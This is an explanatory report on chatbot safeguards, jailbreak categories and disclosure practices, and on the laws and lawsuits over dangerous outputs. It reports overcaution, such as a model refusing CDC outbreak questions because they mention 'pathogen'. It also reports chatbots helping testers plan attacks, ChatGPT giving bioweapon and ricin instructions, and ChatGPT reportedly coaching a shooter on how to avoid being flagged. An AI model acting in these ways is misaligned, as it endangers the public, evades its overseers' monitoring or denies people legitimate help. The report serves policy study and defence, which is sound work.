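# Chatbot providers' duties to block dangerous outputs, and the disclosure of jailbreaks

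## What providers are asked to block, and what a jailbreak is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, using models trained on very large amounts of text. That text includes chemistry, microbiology and computer security, so a capable model can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Governments, prosecutors and providers (the companies that offer a chatbot, or the model behind it, to users) broadly agree that a chatbot should refuse to give such help. They disagree about what a provider owes when the refusal fails, and about what a person who finds a way around the refusals should do with the discovery.

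### The outputs at issue

Dangerous outputs are answers that could help someone cause serious harm. Organisations' lists of them differ, but the same few subjects recur. Developers' own risk assessments typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with sophisticated cyberattacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nonprofit FAR.AI also tests for help with explosives (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

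Prosecutors have pressed providers to block help with planning shootings, a more everyday kind of harm. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in December 2026. They asked the companies to prevent chatbots from explaining how to modify firearms illegally, buy a gun without a background check or build an untraceable one. They cited a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, all of which they link to chatbot conversations.

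Much of this knowledge has honest uses, and harmful requests are hardest to separate from legitimate ones in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four groups. It prohibits help with ransomware or with sabotage of power and water systems. It also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, because the same work is equally useful to criminals. Searching for flaws that other tools could find is in a lower-risk group, in which Anthropic allows many requests but still blocks a large fraction. It intends to allow ordinary debugging and log analysis.

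A search engine can lead to some of the same material by linking to pages that other people wrote, and a hosting service stores what its users upload. A chatbot instead writes new text for the person asking, and it can then answer follow-up questions and correct that person's mistakes.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A provider whose own model wrote the answer has a weaker claim to that protection, because anyone who helped create the information counts as a source of it under the statute. State attorneys general have tended to argue from product safety instead. A coalition of 42 of them called for safety testing, recall procedures and consumer warnings (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*,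 2025). Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The suits are not mainly about weapons, but an argument about defective design could also apply to dangerous outputs.

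### One request through the layers

A user might ask a chatbot for working code to exploit a flaw in a company's server. The user may be a thief or a tester the company has hired, and either might make the request in exactly the same words.

Providers use several safeguards at once because they expect each to fail sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth and describes developers combining measures in training, deployment and monitoring after release.

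The model itself is one safeguard, because its developer trains it before release to decline requests of this kind. In most cases, the exchange with our user would end there. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explained a known weakness of this training to the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. A language model receives both the provider's rules and the user's message as text, and its reply depends on which carries more weight in that conversation, not on fixed if-then rules. Developers also cannot train the model against every possible wording.

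Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen the conversation from outside the model. An input classifier can check each request as it comes in. If it flags our user's message, the main model doesn't answer; with Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. An input classifier can miss a harmful request that looks routine. It also can't reliably tell the thief from the tester, because they differ in who they are and what authority they have. For now, Anthropic blocks both. It offers Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a limited group of trusted organisations.

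A classifier can also read the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question gets a dangerous one. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's classifiers check both the question and the answer, while OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and can stop a response midway. Checking the answer can also miss dangerous content, because code that looks like routine engineering can be the piece an attacker lacked.

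Anthropic cited these outer checks to SecurityWeek when disputing one researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. A spokesperson said that people have long been able to coax nearly all language models past their conversational refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers running. That is a fair description of the design, but it does not establish how often the classifiers catch what the model lets through.

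In the last layer, staff and automated tools review stored conversations for patterns of misuse, then close accounts or improve the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to make this possible, and has lost some customer goodwill as a result. This review can stop the next request, but it cannot take back code that our user has already copied.

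Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly fall outside this scheme. Someone who runs such a model on a private machine can leave out the classifiers and has no account for a provider to review.

Classifiers also block harmless requests, which is called over-blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that the refusals would frustrate users. A provider can adjust this balance after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that, after changes, the biology classifier triggers on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

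### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" comes from consumer electronics, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions on a device, most famously Apple's phones. A chatbot jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some writers call this a "bypass".

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three types according to what they let out. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that was blocked only as a safety margin, and that answer is very unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak extracts a specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of dangerous requests, so an attacker can reuse it for one request after another.

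Anthropic published this division just after it suspended Fable 5 because of a government order over a reported jailbreak. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor, a result in which it had an obvious interest. The scheme is still useful because it distinguishes the failure of a safeguard from the release of something dangerous. However, the provider decides how wide the safety margin is, and a wider margin means more bypasses count as minor.

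"Universal" has no fixed threshold either. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the word for techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, and reports finding at least one in every system it tested. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests within a single domain, such as chemical weapons. A technique could meet FAR.AI's definition and be useless outside chemistry, so counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

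Breadth is only part of what makes a jailbreak serious. A method that unlocks every answer of a weak model may give an attacker nothing that a library would not. What an answer adds to a person's existing means is called uplift, or capability gain. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum treats uplift as the most important dimension in its draft rating scale for cyber jailbreaks, released for comment in November 2026.

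### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary bug

A typical software bug is in particular lines of code. The same input usually triggers it every time, and a programmer fixes it by rewriting those lines. People who work on jailbreaks have borrowed much of their vocabulary from software security, including "vulnerability", "patch" and "disclosure", but these terms don't fit jailbreaks exactly.

Models behave statistically. They can respond differently to similar requests, as Kumari notes, and a prompt that fails once may succeed when someone repeats or slightly alters it. People who find a jailbreak therefore report how often it works, and the provider reports a lower success rate after fixing it. Even Anthropic's fix for the bypass that preceded the suspension, a new classifier, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases rather than in every case.

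Repairs also have side effects. That same classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than its predecessor did. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in the early 2020s that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and are either expensive or significantly reduce performance. They also thought such attacks were too brittle to do much damage outside the laboratory, but that judgement now seems less accurate. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks.

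There is disagreement about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's case partly supports both sides. The company had its new classifier ready within eighteen days of the government's order, so a targeted repair can be quick. But working that fast led to over-blocking, and removing the false alarms without letting the jailbreak work again takes longer.

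Finally, a prompt that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models too. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, but the vendors can often install the same corrected component. AI companies have no shared component to replace, so each has to adjust its own safeguards. Someone who finds such a prompt and tells only one company may leave the others exposed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute included how companies might work together on attacks that transfer between models in their open questions about reporting programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

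### Two kinds of duty, three routes for a finding

Suppose a diner falls ill after a restaurant meal. One kind of rule holds the restaurant responsible, however clean its kitchen. Another kind requires the restaurant to keep its fridges cold, train its cooks and record its checks. If it did all this, the illness alone does not put it in breach.

Rules for chatbots divide in the same way. An outcome duty depends on what the chatbot said or the harm that followed. A process duty depends on whether the provider assessed the risk and took reasonable, documented precautions. Companies' own safety frameworks take the process approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes frameworks in which a developer identifies its key risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them and adds safeguards if it has. Public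 officials often want both kinds of duty. The prosecutors who wrote about guns asked companies to stop chatbots from giving certain information, which comes close to an outcome duty, and to publish and audit their firearm policies, which is a process duty.

If our user gets past the classifiers with a jailbreak and obtains the exploit code, that answer alone puts the provider in breach of a strict outcome duty. The provider may still have done everything a process duty requires, at least until it learns of the vulnerability.

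Whether it learns, and who else does, depends on the finder, who has three main routes.

- **Keep the finding confidential.** OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, for CBRN jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and may not reveal their findings without the company's consent, in Anthropic's case even after a fix.
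- **Disclose it after a fix.** The finder reports privately, observes an embargo while the provider repairs the flaw, and then publishes. Conventional cybersecurity has worked this way for decades. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 resembles it: anyone may submit without an NDA, agree a publication date with the company and tell other affected providers.
- **Publish at once.** Many finders simply post their jailbreaks on X, where providers, researchers and criminals all see them at the same moment.

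Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for the middle route, and Barton-Cooper writes partly from his own frustrations as a finder, so their account of the confidential programmes is a critic's account. The choice of route also affects people other than the finder. A private report gives one company knowledge that it may have to act on, while a public one also informs regulators and possible claimants, and shows the method to anyone who wants to use it before the repair is ready. The arguments about providers' duties and about disclosure therefore both concern what a provider must do, and what the finder may say, once the provider knows of a jailbreak.

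## The view that providers should answer for what the chatbot says

Some people argue that a provider has failed if its chatbot gives a would-be attacker usable advice, however carefully the provider tested the model beforehand. This is the simplest form of the outcome duty. Campaign groups, plaintiffs' lawyers and some prosecutors argue for versions of it, and several countries' laws already contain parts of it.

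The first argument for this view is that the provider's own model wrote the answer. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, argues that companies can no longer claim to be neutral when their products generate content and create risks in the real world. The provider also profits from the product, while strangers bear the loss if an answer helps someone attack them. A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage has less reason to spend on preventing it.

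The provider is also best placed to prevent the harm. It trains the model, sets the classifiers, and can read the conversation and close the account. An attacker's intended victims can do none of this and usually don't know the conversation exists. They would also struggle to prove afterwards that the company had been careless, since the company holds most of the evidence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are the people who make money from them (NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). Under an outcome duty, the victim would need little from the company's files beyond the transcript.

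These arguments do not show how much a chatbot's answer contributed to a particular attack. The attacker still chose to attack and might have found the same facts elsewhere.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, holds this view. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that requests for help with violence "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". The 21 American prosecutors from the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence who wrote to AI companies on 3 December 2026 take a similar position on guns. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want chatbots to block certain firearms information. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by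 recasting the conversation as role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use" without mentioning firearms specifically.

### The CCDH and CNN test

CCDH published its main evidence in March 2026, in a report called *Killer Apps*. Working with CNN, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and opened accounts on ten products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues. According to Security Management's *For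 Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers gave the chatbots clues to the user's motives, such as racist or antisemitic language, before asking about places to attack and weapons to use.

Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused in 68% of cases and My AI in 54%. The other six products helped in more than half of their responses. ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence, and Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice about rifles. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

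CCDH also counted how often a chatbot tried to talk the user out of an attack. Claude did so in 76% of responses and was the only product to do it consistently. This is higher than its refusal rate, so if both figures cover the same responses, Claude sometimes discouraged the user without fully refusing.

In a summary reposted as beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH concludes that "the guardrails exist" and that most companies choose not to use them. Differences between products support the first half of that claim. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI refused most requests and ChatGPT did not. If the underlying models were similar, the difference came from what each company built around them. The researchers openly posed as attackers and used no jailbreak, so the companies cannot blame these results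 on a clever user.

The test provides much less evidence about danger. Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. A campus map or a comparison of rifles may add little to what a search engine offers, and CCDH did not measure whether the answers would have made an attack more likely to succeed. The published rates also don't cover harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools, politicians or hunting would have scored perfectly. The results do show that many chatbots failed to connect an openly violent purpose with the practical question that followed it. Kaun makes the same criticism of most of the chatbots, though not of Claude.

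### The Wall Street Journal's report on biological weapons

CCDH's attackers were fictional, but on 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and counterterrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). One user obtained instructions for making the poison ricin and then said they wanted to kill their parents (Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026)).

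According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. OpenAI still lowered the risk rating that autumn, and executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If that account is right, the company deliberately accepted a higher risk of dangerous answers in order to refuse fewer legitimate requests, and people outside the company bore part of that risk. Supporters of outcome duties worry about this kind of decision.

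However, while the report is good evidence that safeguards failed on an extremely serious subject, it is weak evidence of how much danger followed. It does not establish that anyone made a weapon, and nobody has shown how many of the users meant harm. CybersecAsia notes that some prompts of this kind may have been stress tests. "Hundreds" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many similar requests ChatGPT refused. Instructions that look correct to an expert may still be too hard for a beginner to carry out in a lab, and The Decoder treats it as an open question whether chatbots create new risk or only make existing information easier to find.

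### Content rules in Britain, Australia and China

Parliament designed Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that the Act also covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites or databases. A chatbot with neither feature can fall outside most of the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content.

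Those duties require a provider to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and act swiftly when it learns of any. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties apply only if the content is illegal, and many offences require intent, which is hard to apply to software. The Act therefore uses the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. Advice on choosing a rifle could be dangerous in the circumstances without being illegal content.

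Australia's industry standard for "designated internet services", in force since December 2024, was written with generative AI in mind. It deals with the worst types of online material, including child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material and material that instructs people in serious crime or violence. One category of service it regulates is "high impact generative AI", which broadly means a service that people could use to produce material that Australia's classification scheme would ban or restrict to adults. A provider can stay out of this category by building in controls that make the risk of producing such material immaterial. A provider within it must keep testing its models for this risk and adjust them to reduce it. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. The standard thus classifies these services by what they can produce, but mostly requires providers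 to work on safeguards.

China comes closest to holding the provider responsible as an author. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, give providers the responsibility of a producer of online content. The Measures forbid, among other things, output that incites subversion of the state or promotes terrorism or violence. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

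A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns this into numbers. It is formally a recommendation, but providers can use it to prepare for the security assessment that public services need. It asks a provider to maintain three banks of questions and to test the service on samples from them:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable answers |
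| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

With the minimum samples, a service can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 general questions. It may answer up to 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and wrongly refuse up to 15 of the 300 legitimate ones. The limit on wrongful refusals stops a provider from passing by refusing everything, which the CCDH test could not prevent.

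A service that refused 95% of forbidden requests would still answer 50,000 out of every million. Users can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who made 14 attempts would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

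Because the test uses a sample of questions, the result depends partly on chance. A service whose true refusal rate is 93% would answer 21 of 300 forbidden questions on average, but it would stay within the limit of 15 about one time in ten. A service at exactly 95% would pass only a little more than half the time, so a careful provider has to aim for a rate above 95%.

The standard's list of risks also ranges from subversion and discrimination to commercial infringement, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles chemistry or pathogens. The Chinese rules show that a regulator can set a numerical standard for refusals, but also that even a government with a strict view of forbidden speech has had to accept some errors.

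### Chatbots under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, has no rules specific to chatbots. In March 2026 Kaun proposed a two-stage remedy. Regulators would first treat chatbots as hosting services, on the ground that they store what users type. Providers would then have to offer a way to report illegal content and comply with official orders to act against it. Later, legislators would amend the Act to create a category for chatbots, because its strongest protections apply to platforms that spread information to the public, and a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

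On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", the first AI chatbot to receive that status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function (Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

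OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and threats to public security. An outside auditor must check its work every year, and approved researchers will be able to request data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The designation is also narrower than it first appears. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, a limit Kaun had warned of before the decision. A model can write weapons instructions from what it learned in training, without searching, and it is unclear how far the designation covers such an answer. The Commission will be able to examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT, so its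 supervision over the coming months may settle this. Other assistants that search the web could also be designated if they grow large enough, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers the models themselves.

The DSA doesn't make a provider liable for each bad answer. A company breaches these duties by assessing or managing its risks badly, and a single transcript would at most be evidence that it had done so.

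### Claims for damages after an attack

The United States has no federal equivalent of these content rules, so much of the argument there has moved to the courts. Victims generally sue for negligence or product liability. In negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care and injured them by failing to act reasonably. In product liability, they argue that the product was defective. Courts applying strict liability do not ask whether the maker was careful, which brings this claim closer to an outcome duty. Claimants must still prove that a defect existed and that it caused the harm, and companies can dispute whether a chatbot's answers count as a product.

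NPR counted more than 40 lawsuits filed by September 2026 against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. The most prominent dispute concerns killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

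Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the complaints. The company closed the account and did not tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her how to avoid being flagged again, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

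Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty students, teachers and other witnesses sued on 2 September, and British Columbia's government sued later that month over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the witnesses' claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

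The suits make two distinct complaints, one about what ChatGPT said and the other about what OpenAI's staff did after reading the attacker's conversations. On the first, the April plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and the family of a wounded child alleged in an earlier claim that the chatbot gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance". On the second, the plaintiffs say that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September complaints also allege that the public relations team overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls this false and says that neither politics nor public relations played a part.

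The second complaint seems stronger because it rests on a warning the company had already received. But it lends less support to an outcome duty than the publicity might suggest, because a court could find that OpenAI should have called the police without deciding that a provider must answer for every sentence its model writes.

No court has yet held OpenAI liable for the shooting. The company has asked the California court to dismiss the suits so that judges and jurors in British Columbia can hear them. It argues that the witnesses and records are there and that the case raises questions about local policing, schools and firearms rules (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December 2026 the judge, Jaqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs, which OpenAI had tried to keep sealed. She called ChatGPT's responses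 "a central issue in these cases" but did not rule on what the logs prove. She allowed redactions where the conversations involved tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports.

Other cases are at a similarly early stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to continue alongside a separate one for his mother, because the two deaths raise different questions. The mother's case is now in a California state court with about a dozen other claims of product liability and consumer fraud against OpenAI (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its attorney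 general is criminally investigating whether the company is responsible for a shooting at Florida State University. In several of these cases OpenAI may argue that the user broke its rules or got around its safeguards, a defence that courts have not yet fully tested.

### Whether providers must alert the police

No U.S. federal statute requires an AI company to report a user who asks how to build a weapon or appears to be planning an attack. OpenAI did not break any reporting law when it banned the users in the Wall Street Journal's story without telling anyone.

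Negligence law might supply a duty where statutes don't. In the United States, people ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but courts make exceptions for special relationships. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable victim when a patient makes a serious threat. An AI company that reads a flagged conversation knows some of what a therapist might know. But it has no clinical relationship with the user, often can't tell fantasy from intention, and may have no named victim to warn. The Tumbler Ridge cases could show how far courts will extend the therapist's duty to AI companies.

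For now, the companies set their own thresholds for referring users to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others (Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*). By April 2026, after the shooting, the wording was firmer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that reviewers can make a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company has told Canadian lawmakers that it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under its new protocols, and Altman has apologised for the company's failure to do so.

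*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Judging whether the threshold is right would also require knowing how many referrals prevented violence, how many sent officers to the homes of harmless users, such as people writing thrillers, and how many dangerous users the company missed. A mandatory duty would probably raise the number of referrals sharply, because companies would report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Users in distress might also become less willing to say what they were thinking.

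Some legislators want to replace the companies' discretion with legal duties to report. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats to the authorities. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in the most advanced models.

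Other legal systems already go further. China's Measures require providers to report users they find using the service for illegal activities. In the EU, Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to inform the police promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If regulators adopted Kaun's proposal to treat chatbots as hosts, chatbot providers would have this duty too.

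### The objection that no provider can guarantee every answer

Providers object that they cannot meet an outcome duty, because nobody can test a model against every wording of a question. They argue that every company would be in breach if a single bad answer were enough.

This objection is mostly wrong about the laws just described, which do not require perfection. The British duties call for proportionate measures, and the DSA calls for mitigation that is "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Australia's standard calls for providers to test and adjust their models, and a Chinese service can pass even if it answers 15 out of 300 forbidden questions. But this reply also creates a problem for people who hold the strict view, because a duty to take proportionate measures is largely a process duty, and CCDH's demand for total refusal goes beyond anything these laws require.

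Supporters have a better answer in strict liability. If a bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler may have to pay even if its inspections were excellent. The bottler isn't required to prevent every explosion, but it pays for the harm when one happens, and it decides how much to spend on inspection. A chatbot provider could likewise have to pay for the harm its answers cause, without any regulator claiming that it could have prevented every harmful answer.

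The comparison is weaker in one respect. A bottler gains nothing from leaving a dangerous flaw in place and can inspect more without spoiling the drink, but a provider's easiest way to avoid bad answers is to refuse more questions, including good ones. If it must pay for harmful answers but earns little from any single helpful one, it will tend to refuse too much. Excessive refusal already happens without strict liability. Digi.no reported that earlier in 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen". Critics also object on free-speech grounds to laws that push companies to say less.

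OpenAI's latest restrictions reflect the same pressure. On 30 October 2026, with the Tumbler Ridge suits pending, the company said ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that could be misused for violence, even when nothing suggested violent intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers can still ask about preventing or de-escalating violence. For users of every age, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks or explain which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, even if the details are available elsewhere online. It will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. These limits may deny some help to people who want to imitate a past attacker, but OpenAI says they apply whatever the user's "reason for asking", so ChatGPT will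 also refuse to tell a historian how a gunman got his rifle.

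## The view that providers should owe reasonable, documented safeguards

People who favour requiring reasonable safeguards point out that the AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. They argue that if all providers fail sometimes, a rule against failure treats careful and careless companies alike. They want the law to require precautions in proportion to the danger, and proof that the company tested them.

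The best argument for a process duty is that it applies before a model is released, when the company can still strengthen its safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. Victims can usually enforce an outcome duty only after the harm, by suing for damages. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful, but a deliberately released disease could cause far more damage than any company could pay for.

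A duty to keep records also helps with the complaint that only the companies can see how their safety systems work, because a regulator can demand test results even if no victim sues. Because the duty is to act reasonably, a provider can defend its decision to answer a hospital's question about a virus.

The European Union and three American states have passed laws of this kind for the most advanced models. The laws all require companies to document how they manage severe risks, but they differ on who decides whether the result is good enough.

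### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 55 applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they pose a "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do harm on a large scale across the EU. According to Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which reproduces the article, a provider of such a model has four duties:

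- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intrusion.

These duties don't specify questions that a chatbot must refuse, so one bad answer is not in itself a breach. A provider does breach them if it skips the tests, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

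The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on Article 55 assumed the article would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Developers of open-weight models have no general exemption. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence can relieve a developer of some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

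A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, by following a European technical standard, or by persuading the Commission that its other measures are adequate. The approved code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. CSET called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

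### The Code's steps from risk to release

Before a company releases a model that gives unusually good laboratory advice, the Code requires it to identify the systemic risks. Every signatory must examine four: CBRN attacks and accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The CBRN category includes making a weapon significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or significantly more destructive. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as one in which a user with some chemistry training wants to make a toxin.

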